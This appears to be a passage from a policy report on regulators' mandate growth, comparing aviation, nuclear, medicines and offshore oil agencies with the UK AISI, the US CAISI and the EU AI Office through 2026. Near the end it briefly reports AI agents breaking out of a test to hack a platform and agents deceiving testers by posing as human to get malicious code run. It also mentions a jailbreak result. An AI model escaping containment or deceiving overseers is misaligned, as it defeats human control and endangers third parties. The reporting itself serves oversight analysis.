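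Under the judgment, an institution's right to give an opinion depends on the tasks it already has, so it can't use the right to claim authority over a new subject, at least if a court is willing to enforce that limit. Once lawmakers assign it a new task, however, the right extends to that subject too, as happened when EU governments made the ECB the supervisor of the euro area's largest banks in 2013. The ECB gave an opinion on that plan, but the expansion followed a banking crisis and used a treaty power that governments had agreed long before.

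The ECB's December 2021 opinion on the draft AI Act contrasts with that of the data protection bodies. The draft assigned market surveillance of banks' AI to financial supervisors, which might have included the ECB. The ECB asked for the law to state clearly that it did not have this role. It reasoned that market surveillance protects people whom an AI system might harm, while its own task is to keep banks sound. Under Article 74 of the final Act, national authorities do this work for the large banks and report to the ECB anything relevant to its supervision.

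The EDPS and the ECB had similar rights to be consulted on the same draft but used them in opposite ways. The data protection authorities saw AI supervision as an extension of protecting fundamental rights, while the ECB saw it as a distraction with little connection to its expertise. A duty to consult gives an agency a chance to ask for more work, but whether it does so seems to depend on how it sees its own job.

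### Whether consultation caused the growth

Most of the growth in these cases appears to have come from remits that were already wide and from decisions governments made for other reasons. The right to be consulted under GDPR Article 36(4) is the same in every EU country, so it cannot explain why France planned to give its data protection authority responsibility for 15 areas of AI while Germany did not choose its own. The Commission's draft already included the EDPS's new role before the joint opinion, and the ECB's largest new task came from a crisis.

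Consultation may still have had an effect that this comparison misses. The Commission knew in early 2021 that the EDPS would give an opinion on its proposal after publication, and it may have included a role for data protection authorities to avoid a fight. There is also no good comparison from before these authorities had a right to be consulted. A 1995 EU directive already required governments to consult their data protection authorities on some rules, so most of the authorities have had some version of this right for as long as they have dealt with modern AI.

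The evidence is stronger that the subjects the authorities discuss have changed. The duty to consult gave the data protection bodies a formal occasion to comment on the whole AI Act, and they used it to take positions on group harms, policing and product testing. They did so again in 2026. Repeatedly giving opinions on such matters can expand an authority's remit through practice. The authorities could have published the same views on their own initiative, as they did in 2024, but a formal request gives them a deadline, a reason to assign staff and a better claim to lawmakers' attention.

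The wording that decides which bills require consultation probably matters more than the duty to consult. "Personal data" sounded like a specialised subject when governments wrote the first data protection laws, but computers now process such data in almost every public service and business. The data protection authorities' right to comment therefore expanded without lawmakers having to vote on each new sector. A duty to consult an AI safety agency on any law "relating to AI" would probably expand in the same way, and faster, because bills on schools, copyright and policing already deal with AI. If the duty instead covered only laws that depend on measuring what frontier models can do, the agency would have good reason to comment on a licensing threshold but little claim to advise on whether schools should use chatbots.

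## Case histories of aviation, nuclear, medicines and offshore oil regulators

The American regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors, medicines and offshore drilling can stop a company from selling or running its product, whereas the bodies that governments consult on draft laws can only give opinions. The regulators' records also go back decades. Three of the four had a promotional double mandate, a duty to help an industry grow as well as police it, or took over from an agency that had one. People know these histories largely because something went wrong, so the histories are better evidence of how capture and excessive caution arise than of how often they do.

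### Aviation: manufacturers that certify their own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 gave what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) two jobs, promoting civil aviation and regulating its safety. These jobs are usually compatible, because people avoid flying if they think it is unsafe, but they conflict when a precaution is expensive and the danger is uncertain. Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?* reports that this dual mandate drew criticism after ValuJet flight 592 crashed in May 1996, killing all 110 people on board.

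Congress's *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996*, enacted that October, made safety and security the highest priorities in air commerce and replaced the FAA's duty to "promote" aviation with a duty to "encourage" it. A critic named Schiavo says a note to the bill stated that there was no intention of changing how the FAA worked, according to a PBS account reproduced in an online forum post, *The FAA's mission has changed awhile back*. The duty to encourage aviation is still in the U.S. Code, under *Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce*.

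A change in who checked the aircraft probably mattered more than the change of verb. The FAA has let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work for more than 50 years, because they know the product and the agency has too few engineers. In 2005 it created a programme that let companies manage this work themselves. Boeing employs representatives who decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets the rules. The FAA reviews their work according to risk and issues the certificate. It intended to delegate familiar, low-risk designs and keep its own engineers for new or safety-critical ones.

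The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated most of the certification tasks for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification tasks to the company. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

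The MAX had new flight-control software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, false readings from that sensor made the software push the nose down more than 20 times, until the pilots lost control. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

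The committee's staff called this "regulatory capture". Their best evidence is that FAA managers twice overruled the agency's own technical experts in favour of Boeing's business interests, once over rudder cables on the MAX and once over lightning protection on the 787. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of Boeing's representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure". Some representatives raised safety concerns inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. In a 2020 survey of the FAA's certification service, 56 per cent of staff thought outside influence was affecting safety.

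The two overruled decisions come closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, but neither concerned the software that caused the crashes. Ignorance explains the FAA's approval of the software at least as much as favouritism does, since the agency could not properly judge a feature that it had mostly left to Boeing. American airlines also had an excellent safety record under delegation, with one passenger death between 2010 and 2018 on more than 10 million flights a year. The committee argues that this record made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

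Legislators also wanted more delegation, and a law signed in October 2018 required the FAA to use its delegation powers fully and reduce delays. Lion Air flight 610 crashed 24 days later. Congress repealed those provisions in its December 2020 reform, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. The reform also made it unlawful to put undue pressure on company representatives.

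The FAA also may not delegate approval of a critical or novel feature to a company until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond to that feature, according to the House Transportation Committee's summary, *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020). Since 2022 it must also approve each new company representative who does the certifying. These rules keep delegation but return unfamiliar features to the FAA, which therefore needs engineers who can recognise them.

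The FAA's legal powers barely changed between 2005 and 2018, but its practical role shrank a great deal. The same could happen to an AI safety agency if a law let it accept developers' own tests and its budget did not keep up with the number of models. Companies would then do most of the agency's work, even though its mandate would look the same on paper.

### Nuclear power: the charge of over-caution

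From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed reactors. Critics doubted that it could impartially judge projects it wanted to succeed. In 1974 Congress abolished it and split its work between the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing, and a separate development agency that was later absorbed into the Department of Energy.

The split that created the NRC was much cleaner than aviation's, but critics have since complained that the agency is so strict that it almost stopped new reactors from being built. As evidence, they cite Unit 3 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which only in July 2023 became the first reactor to go from initial application to commercial operation under the NRC.

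The gap has other possible causes. Utilities were already cancelling reactors in 1974, as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 frightened investors, and natural gas later became cheap. The company building Vogtle applied for a licence in 2008, received it in 2012 and took another 11 years to build the reactor and start it up. But a builder may need the NRC's permission to change an approved design, so the four years of licensing understate the regulator's part in the delay.

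A stronger version of the charge is that the NRC's mandate left out the harm caused by delaying reactors. Suppose another year reviewing a reactor prevents an expected 0.1 deaths from accidents, but the delay keeps open a coal plant whose smoke kills 20 people a year. A regulator responsible only for nuclear safety should continue the review, because the 20 deaths are outside its remit. Its officials also have a personal reason to be careful, since people will blame them for an accident but rarely for a reactor that doesn't get built.

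Congress responded in July 2024 with the ADVANCE Act. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear power's new rule book* (2026), the act extended the NRC's mission beyond public health and safety to efficiency for the first time since 1974. Under the wording reproduced in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Updating NRC Mission Statement* (2025), licensing must be efficient and must "not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society, but the agency must still provide reasonable assurance of safety.

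The NRC's response to its wider mission was mixed, whereas Niskanen's theory would predict that the agency welcomed it. NRC staff advised that the agency remained an independent regulator with no promotional role, and that social costs and benefits lay outside its legal authority. *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083* stressed that Congress had not changed the agency's independence or expanded its authority. Another NRC paper on the same decision argued that the agency had to adapt, and cited both parties' overwhelming support for the Act. The Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear group, argued in *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society* that the Act's purpose was to advance nuclear energy's social benefits.

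In the mission statement it approved in January 2025, the NRC (2025) says it protects the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. This is weaker than the Atomic Energy Commission's duty to promote the industry, but applicants can quote it when a review runs long.

In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 went further, calling for decisions on new reactors within 18 months and directing the NRC to consider the benefits of nuclear power for the economy and national security. President Trump dismissed Hanson the next month, and Hanson said he had been given no cause. The NRC later reported to Congress on "agencywide cultural reform" under the Act and the order.

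None of this proves political capture, but the new mission makes capture harder to recognise. Officials who cut a review short to please the White House can now defend the decision as efficiency, when before it might have looked like a clear departure from the mandate.

Accident statistics won't show whether faster licensing is safe, at least for a long time. If each of America's 94 reactors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, the country should expect one about every 106 years. If hurried reviews doubled the risk at every reactor, the interval would fall to 53 years, and decades could pass before anyone noticed the change.

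### Medicines: company fees and review deadlines

A company must show the FDA that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Slow reviews had angered companies and patients, particularly people with AIDS. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency promised faster decisions in return. The FDA has worked to deadlines since the early 1990s, and it approves enough products for researchers to look for an effect of those deadlines.

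*Prescription for Error?* (Harvard Magazine, 2008) reports that in 1997 Congress shortened the FDA's standard review deadline to 10 months and kept a six-month deadline for priority medicines. The FDA promised to decide 90 per cent of applications on time, though no law required this. *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (KFF Health News) says the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

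Critics feared that the fees would make the FDA too dependent on the companies. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested a narrower worry, that the deadlines led to worse decisions. They compared when the agency approved new drugs between 1950 and 2004 with later safety problems. Harvard News Office (2008) quotes Carpenter as saying that many approvals came just before the deadline.

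MM&M, a medical marketing magazine, reported on 97 drugs that the FDA had approved since 1993 in the last two months before a deadline. Of these, 14 per cent later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of 216 other drugs. At the lower rate, about 11 fewer of the 97 would have had problems. The groups are small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, which has a rough 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 18 percentage points.

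*News Briefs*, in a clinicians' newsletter, reports that drugs approved just before a deadline had more problems than those approved earlier or after it. Difficult applications may take longer, in which case the drugs approved near the deadline would have been riskier anyway. But if difficulty were the whole explanation, the drugs approved after the deadline should have done worst, unless the extra months allowed reviewers to solve the problems. The drugs approved at the deadline included the painkiller Vioxx, which came off the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

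FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the journal later in 2008, but Carpenter and three other colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2012. Carpenter and his original co-authors did not recommend going back to slow reviews. They argued, as quoted in Psychiatric Times, that more staff and less reliance on deadlines would keep reviews efficient without the added risk.

This is weak evidence of industry capture. A company pays the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and the study did not separate the effect of fees from that of deadlines. Patients also gained from earlier access to medicines that worked. Researchers can estimate how many unsafe drugs the FDA approves because of a deadline, but how many months of earlier access would justify those approvals is a political question.

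The NRC also gets most of its money from the companies it licenses, but it bills applicants by the hour, so the applicant, not the agency, pays for a longer review. The FDA's fee programme lapses every five years unless Congress renews it. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates its commitments with the industry, including how fast it will work.

### How the FDA gained authority over tobacco

The FDA is also an unusually clear example of an agency expanding its own mandate. For decades it had said it had no authority over ordinary cigarettes. In August 1996, under commissioner David Kessler, it reversed that position. The law defined a drug partly as a product "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". The agency argued that nicotine met this definition because evidence had emerged that manufacturers knew it was addictive and designed cigarettes to deliver it. On that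 basis, the agency issued rules against selling cigarettes to children or advertising to them.

This is close to what Maor's theory of reputation would predict, since new information about a serious harm had made the agency's silence embarrassing. It also shows how a technical finding can lead to a political question, because tests showing that nicotine is addictive can't determine whether adults should be free to buy something that may kill them.

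The tobacco companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled against the FDA by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the law required the agency to keep unsafe drugs and devices off the market. Because the FDA had found cigarettes extremely dangerous, it would have to ban them if they fell under that law. But Congress had passed six laws since 1965 that regulated tobacco and left it on sale.

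Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in June 2009. The statute replaced the test of safety and effectiveness with one based on public health for tobacco products, required the agency to reissue much of its 1996 rule, and barred it from banning all cigarettes. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the bill, while rivals complained that limits on advertising would protect its lead. Stigler would have expected this kind of bargain, although the law also did what the FDA had wanted for health reasons.

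The FDA claimed authority over tobacco in 1996 and lost in court, but 13 years after the claim Congress gave it most of what it had asked for, with limits. An AI safety agency with powers over "frontier models" might similarly claim authority over the products that other companies build on them. Such a claim would probably face more resistance now than in 1996, because since 2024 American courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. A technical institute would face less resistance, because it is hard to sue an institute for publishing a study on a new subject.

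### Offshore oil: a split and a merger

Interior Secretary James Watt, not Congress, created the Minerals Management Service, the former US offshore oil regulator, by order in January 1982, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Salazar moves revenue duties out of MMS; details restructuring*. The service leased areas of seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and policed safety on the rigs.

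These jobs conflict whenever an inspector considers stopping production. Suppose a platform produces 20,000 barrels a day at $80 each and owes the government 18.75 per cent of the revenue. Closing it for ten days would delay $3 million in payments that the inspector's own agency collects. An agency that reports billions in revenue each year has a reason to care about such payments, even though the money went to the Treasury and other funds rather than to the service's staff.

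The evidence of improper relations with companies was unusually direct. Associated Press' *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026) describes a 2008 report by the department's inspector general, which found that employees had accepted gifts, steered contracts to favoured clients, and used drugs and had sex with staff of the companies they regulated. Much of this concerned a Colorado office that handled oil the government received in place of cash. But in May 2010 the inspector general also reported that an inspector in Louisiana had examined a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it, and recorded no violations.

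The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing eleven people and spilling nearly 5 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico over three months. Within weeks the government ordered the break-up of the Minerals Management Service. The Interior Department blamed the service's "overly broad mandate and inherently conflicted missions", among other weaknesses in the system. By October 2011 separate bureaus handled leasing and safety, and a third office collected the revenue. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management* (2011) listed independent safety oversight as one of the aims.

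The split was incomplete because the leasing and safety bureaus reported to the same assistant secretary. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that supports government whistleblowers, predicted in its press release *Why the Breakup of MMS Won't Work* that the plan would fail. PEER said the plan only hid deeper problems and called for independent review. No spill of that size has happened in American waters since, but none had happened in the decades before it either, so the lack of another is little evidence that the new structure worked.

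The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, an order signed on 10 July 2026, reunited offshore leasing and safety by merging the two bureaus responsible for them, but left revenue collection separate. It said that the bureaus had duplicated management and overlapping staff, and that the safety rules written since 2010 would stay in force. The department oversees nearly 2,000 leases and 1,300 offshore structures, and carries out about 12,000 inspections a year. The order also presented the merger as a way to advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities, which is effectively a promotional aim.

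Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM* quotes the offshore industry's association as welcoming closer coordination because two agencies applying one law could cause delays. gCaptain's *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* calls the merger a notable departure from the framework set up after the disaster. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reports that senior Democrats feared weaker oversight, and *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports the same fear among people who had investigated the old regulator.

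The main factual dispute is over what caused the disaster. The Interior Department now says that reviews traced it mainly to failures by companies rather than to the old agency's organisation. The presidential commission that investigated the spill found serious mistakes by BP and its contractors, but it called the root causes systemic and said that government policy had to change as well as industry practice. Even if companies caused the accident, a better regulator might have prevented it, so the department's point does not show that the old structure was harmless.

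Seven weeks after the merger, the new agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, was preparing to leave for Halliburton, an oilfield services company (Patteson 2026, *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). The move shows how close the regulator and the industry are, in an agency that once again handles both leasing and safety, though a job change alone is not evidence of favouritism.

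The offshore split lasted about 15 years, whereas nuclear licensing and promotion have been in separate agencies for more than 50. The legal form explains some of that difference, and public attitudes and industry pressure may also contribute. An Interior Secretary divided the offshore agency by order, so another Secretary could reunite it the same way. Merging the NRC with the Department of Energy would take an act of Congress. Ministers and officials set up AISI and CAISI without a statute, and they could give either one a promotional task just as easily.

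### How AI safety agencies compare

| | Aviation | Nuclear | Medicines | Offshore oil | AI safety agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | One dominant American maker of large airliners | A few dozen plant operators and designers | Hundreds | Dozens of operators | About five at the frontier |
| Speed of technical change | Years for a new design | Decades | About ten years to develop a drug | Gradual, with jumps such as deepwater drilling | New models every few months |
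| Source of test data | Manufacturers, whose own staff check much of it | Applicants, with checks by the regulator | Trials that companies run or pay for | Operators' records and government inspections | Agencies' own tests and developers' results |
| Funding | Mostly taxes on air travel | Mostly industry fees | Mostly industry fees for drug reviews | Public money, rents and inspection fees | Mostly public money |
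| Promotional duty | Must "encourage" aviation | None in name, but must not unnecessarily limit nuclear power | None, but must review promptly | Leasing and safety in one agency again | Usually none of their own, though parent departments often promote AI |
| Power to stop a product | Can refuse a certificate or ground aircraft | Can refuse a licence or shut a reactor | Can refuse or withdraw approval | Can halt operations | None at AISI or CAISI; the EU's AI Office can restrict models |

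AI safety agencies do well on two of these measures. They run many of their own tests, while the older regulators mostly check what companies submit, and they don't rely on fees from the companies they test. But the older regulators can insist on seeing the data, because a company that withholds it can't sell its product. AISI and CAISI have no such leverage, and losing access to one developer could leave them unable to test a fifth of frontier AI.

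The comparison with AI is least reliable on how the products are used. An airliner carries people between airports, and the FDA approves a medicine for particular conditions, so testers can imitate most of the intended use. A frontier model has too many uses to test them all, and blocking it because of one danger would also deny it to people who use it for other things. An AI regulator would therefore have to weigh one group's interests against another's more often than the FAA does when it certifies a wing.

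The older regulators also have a much longer record of accidents. In December 2018, after the first MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing left the software unchanged. The agency let the aircraft keep flying until after the second crash, and because the estimate was on file, investigators could later ask why. Nobody has comparable data on how often a dangerous capability in a frontier model leads to actual harm, so there would be much less evidence if an AI safety agency were too lenient or too strict.

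## How the remits of AI safety agencies have changed since 2023

In the three years since the two oldest AI safety agencies were founded in November 2023, both have been renamed, and the British one has also moved to a new department. Neither has gained any power over companies, so the changes have mainly been to the subjects they work on. A minister can change those in a speech, so the record consists mostly of announcements, and governments had reasons to exaggerate some changes and play down others.

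### What Britain's institute started with

The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) grew out of a taskforce with a wider remit. *UK Government plans to set up AI Safety Institute* (UKAuthority) mentions a £100 million investment in the taskforce, which was to concentrate on public services at first. The technology secretary described the institute as a "more permanent structure" for the taskforce in a letter to a House of Lords committee, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023). *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reports that the institute kept only the research and testing, while finding new uses for AI in the public sector and building up Britain's own AI capabilities stayed with the department, DSIT.

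AISI began with a narrower remit than its predecessor. It did not inherit the promotional tasks, so it has never had the double mandate of promoting an industry and overseeing its safety, which caused trouble in aviation and offshore oil.

AISI's remaining remit was still very broad. In its launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government promised to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the loss of human control over AI. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* grouped these risks into misuse, effects on society, the safety and security of AI systems, and loss of control. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, from February 2024, set out three functions: testing advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and exchanging information with other bodies.

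In the same month, AISI reported having 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield joined as a research director to lead its work on AI's effects on society.

### Whether the renaming narrowed the remit

On 14 February 2025, seven months after a general election brought Labour to power, the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced a new team that would work with the Home Office to study the criminal misuse of AI, including its use to make images of child sexual abuse (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not the public could download them. The government would share the results with allies but could not discuss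 them publicly.

Kyle then said that the staff were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counted as bias or discrimination, because they were scientists and "not politicians – nor should they be."

The government presented this both as a change and as a continuation of existing work. DSIT's press release of the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but also quotes Kyle as saying that its work "won't change". Ten days later, UK Parliament's written statement *AI Security Institute* (2025) used softer wording, saying that the institute's work didn't "centre on" those subjects and that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

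"Always" is wrong as a description of the formal remit. The launch announcement named bias among the social harms the institute would explore, and Inclusive Design Research Centre's *AI Safety Institute Approach to Evaluations* records that one of the institute's two early case studies was about bias. Critics at the time saw a loss. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes one who thought it unclear whether the government still planned to deal with such risks, and who feared that neglecting them would turn the public against AI. The same article notes that crime and security were already part of the remit, so the new team was less of an addition than the speech suggested.

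The testers' daily work probably changed much less. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published under the old name, still listed effects on society among the institute's priorities. Its examples were whether AI could manipulate people's beliefs and whether its advice was safe, and it did not mention bias there. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said in the press release that the institute had focused on security from the start. AISI also continued its research on manipulation after the renaming, and has since published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people.

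The February 2025 decision formally removed bias from AISI's remit and put more effort into crime. AISI's work on bias had already declined by then. The change fits the definition of mandate redirection better than that of expansion. Counting AISI's publications on bias before and after the renaming would show how much the formal change mattered, though the count would leave out secret results.

The decision to exclude bias from AISI's remit is also the clearest case so far of a government taking a political matter away from an AI safety agency. The exclusion was a little crude, because it removed technical measurement along with political judgement. Suppose a model recommends engineering to 40 per cent of male students and 25 per cent of female students with identical school records. Whether that gap is unfair is a political question, but measuring it is a technical job, and AISI could do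 it on a model that nobody else outside the company had seen. The written statement said that the department dealt with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, but a programme that supports other people's solutions is a poor substitute for early access to a frontier model.

### Britain in 2026: incidents, a new department and more money

By the spring of 2026 the institute had about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express. The 2024 figure counted only technical researchers, so the exact growth is unclear, but the staff has at least doubled and may have quadrupled. Most staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many had turned down far more from AI companies. The newspaper also reported that the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get early access to Mythos, a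 model that Anthropic kept from the public because of its hacking ability. The institute published its findings six days after the model's announcement.

None of this added to the institute's remit. The possibility that AI systems might escape control, which the institute had studied from the start, did not add to it at first either. In February 2026, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, answered a parliamentary question about how the government was coordinating its preparations for such a loss of control by pointing to AISI's research (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

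That answer became less adequate over the summer. In July several of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. In early August AISI disclosed an incident of its own. The Indian Express reports that agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI had acted deceptively during AISI's cybersecurity tests. One invented online identities and posed as a human to get approval for running malicious code on a live website. The attempts failed, and Narayan said that finding such behaviour was what the institute was for. The incident was also evidence that testing itself can be dangerous, which gives a testing agency a stake in how incidents are handled.

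eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Narayan defended voluntary testing but would not rule out a law. In September, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the minister in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asking which reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

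On 12 October Narayan gave AISI the new task of working with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the department for digital and media policy to "develop robust ways" of responding to and containing incidents involving autonomous agents, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Until then the institute had mainly assessed what models could do. Containing an incident means deciding what to switch off, whom to warn and how fast, often before anyone knows exactly what has happened. In the same speech he confirmed that AISI was again testing the newest models, which the White House had for a time kept from foreign testers.

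WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes the UK's measures as preparation for serious incidents, and they were little more than that. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objects in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that they included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

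The task may not stay with AISI. The Budget of 28 October, sixteen days after the speech, set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit that will investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). AISI will gain an operational role if the unit is placed inside it. If the unit goes to the NCSC or stands alone, AISI will only have helped design another body's work, which would hardly be a lasting addition to its remit.

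The same Budget gave AISI an extra £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is for testing, research and developing technical standards, all of which the institute was already doing, and does not say how many years it will cover. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the money to the year's security incidents. The link is reasonable, although the flaws in the programming language PHP that closed websites around the world on 22 October came too late to have much influence on a plan the government announced two days later.

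The British technology trade association techUK says in *Budget Bytes* (2026) that it had asked for more AISI funding in its own submission, and it calls the result "a welcome win". Companies selling AI may benefit from a respected public tester because customers then trust their products more. In Niskanen's theory, the request for a larger budget comes from the head of the bureau. AISI's leaders may also have made one without a public record, since agencies normally make such requests in private.

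The Budget also gave several new subjects to other bodies. A new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million to detect biological threats, and an AI Economics Institute will get £23 million over three years to study jobs, productivity and living standards. By techUK's figures, the package contained at least £415 million for AI security, of which AISI's £120 million is 29 per cent. AISI studies biological weapons and has some of the most sought-after AI researchers in government, so the biosecurity lab at least might have gone to AISI if scarce expertise drew all new work to one agency. Instead, the government spread the work out and gave jobs, which are also a political matter, to a separate institute. This broadly fits Ting's model, in which dividing tasks is better when legislators don't want one agency to move effort to the task it prefers.

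The year's most visible change was AISI's move to the Cabinet Office in July, when Andy Burnham abolished DSIT on his first day as Prime Minister. AISI doesn't seem to have wanted the move. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports a warning from Hogarth that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations. In October, AISI's website still described it as a directorate of DSIT.

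The move did bring the institute closer to people with other aims. The Cabinet Office announced an AI Taskforce at the centre of government to run overall AI strategy and "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth. Narayan, now AI minister, divides his time between the Cabinet Office and the business department. Jade Leung had been AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser at the same time. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with work on economic growth as well as security, including the government's AI Growth Zones. Since the end of September she has been the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser.

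Dunleavy's bureau-shaping theory predicts this kind of change, in which senior officials move towards advising ministers while the agency's formal tasks stay the same. The change may instead simply reflect how few people in government understand frontier models. Either way, one person advised on both growth and danger for a while, without this being recorded in any mandate.

### The United States: more tasks on the same budget

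The American institute began under President Biden in November 2023 with a promise to work with universities and campaign groups as well as companies. It dropped some social subjects early. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) recalls the first public workshop that month, where she asked for bias and discrimination to be part of every working group's work. The plans then included a group on society and technology, which later became one on safety and security. Her account places the start of the narrowing before the 2024 election, though she works for the research organisation Data & Society and had argued for the losing side.

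The larger change came on 3 June 2025, four and a half months into President Trump's second term, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI. The center kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for dangers such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons. It also became "industry's primary point of contact" in government. Two further duties were new:

- It would assess the abilities of foreign AI systems against American ones, and look for threats and weaknesses in them.
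- It would represent American interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

CAISI's comparison of foreign and American systems is largely technical, since a laboratory can run the same test on both. But its duty to resist foreign regulation is political, because no test can determine whether a European rule is burdensome or unnecessary. That duty also commits CAISI to one side of an argument in which its own test results may be evidence. If CAISI found a weak safeguard in an American model, a foreign government could cite the finding to support the kind of rule that CAISI is supposed to oppose.

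In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan gave the center the additional task of checking Chinese models for agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions. The center published its evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek at the end of September. Much of it was ordinary security testing. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The evaluation also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American ones.

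Those repetitions can be counted, but someone must first list the narratives and decide which are misleading, and anyone who disputes those choices will also dispute the score. Seven months earlier, a British minister had told AISI's staff to leave questions of this type to politicians. The two governments thus moved similar institutes, working with similar technology, in opposite directions.

CAISI's budget did not grow with its duties. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years. AISI's extra £120 million would fund CAISI for 16 years at the exchange rate in the New York Times report. Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology director, told a House committee in July 2026 that the center needed more money to recruit testers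 who could earn far more in industry. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of a bill to establish CAISI in law, thought it would eventually need closer to $100 million a year.

Niskanen's theory treats new tasks as a means of getting a larger budget. The American center took on new tasks without a larger budget, while most of AISI's money was for tasks it already had. Ranking the two agencies' mandate expansion by budget would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

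### The EU's AI Office gains real powers

The largest addition of power anywhere went to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission set it up by a decision of January 2024, inside its own department for digital policy, and the AI Act became law that summer. Companies that make general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but for the first year nobody could punish them for ignoring those duties. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the office, has been able to:

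- demand documents and information from a developer;
- evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, with access to the model and if necessary its source code;
- require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
- fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined €15 million, or 15 per cent of its turnover, though any fine must be proportionate. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the office will not have its full powers for another year.

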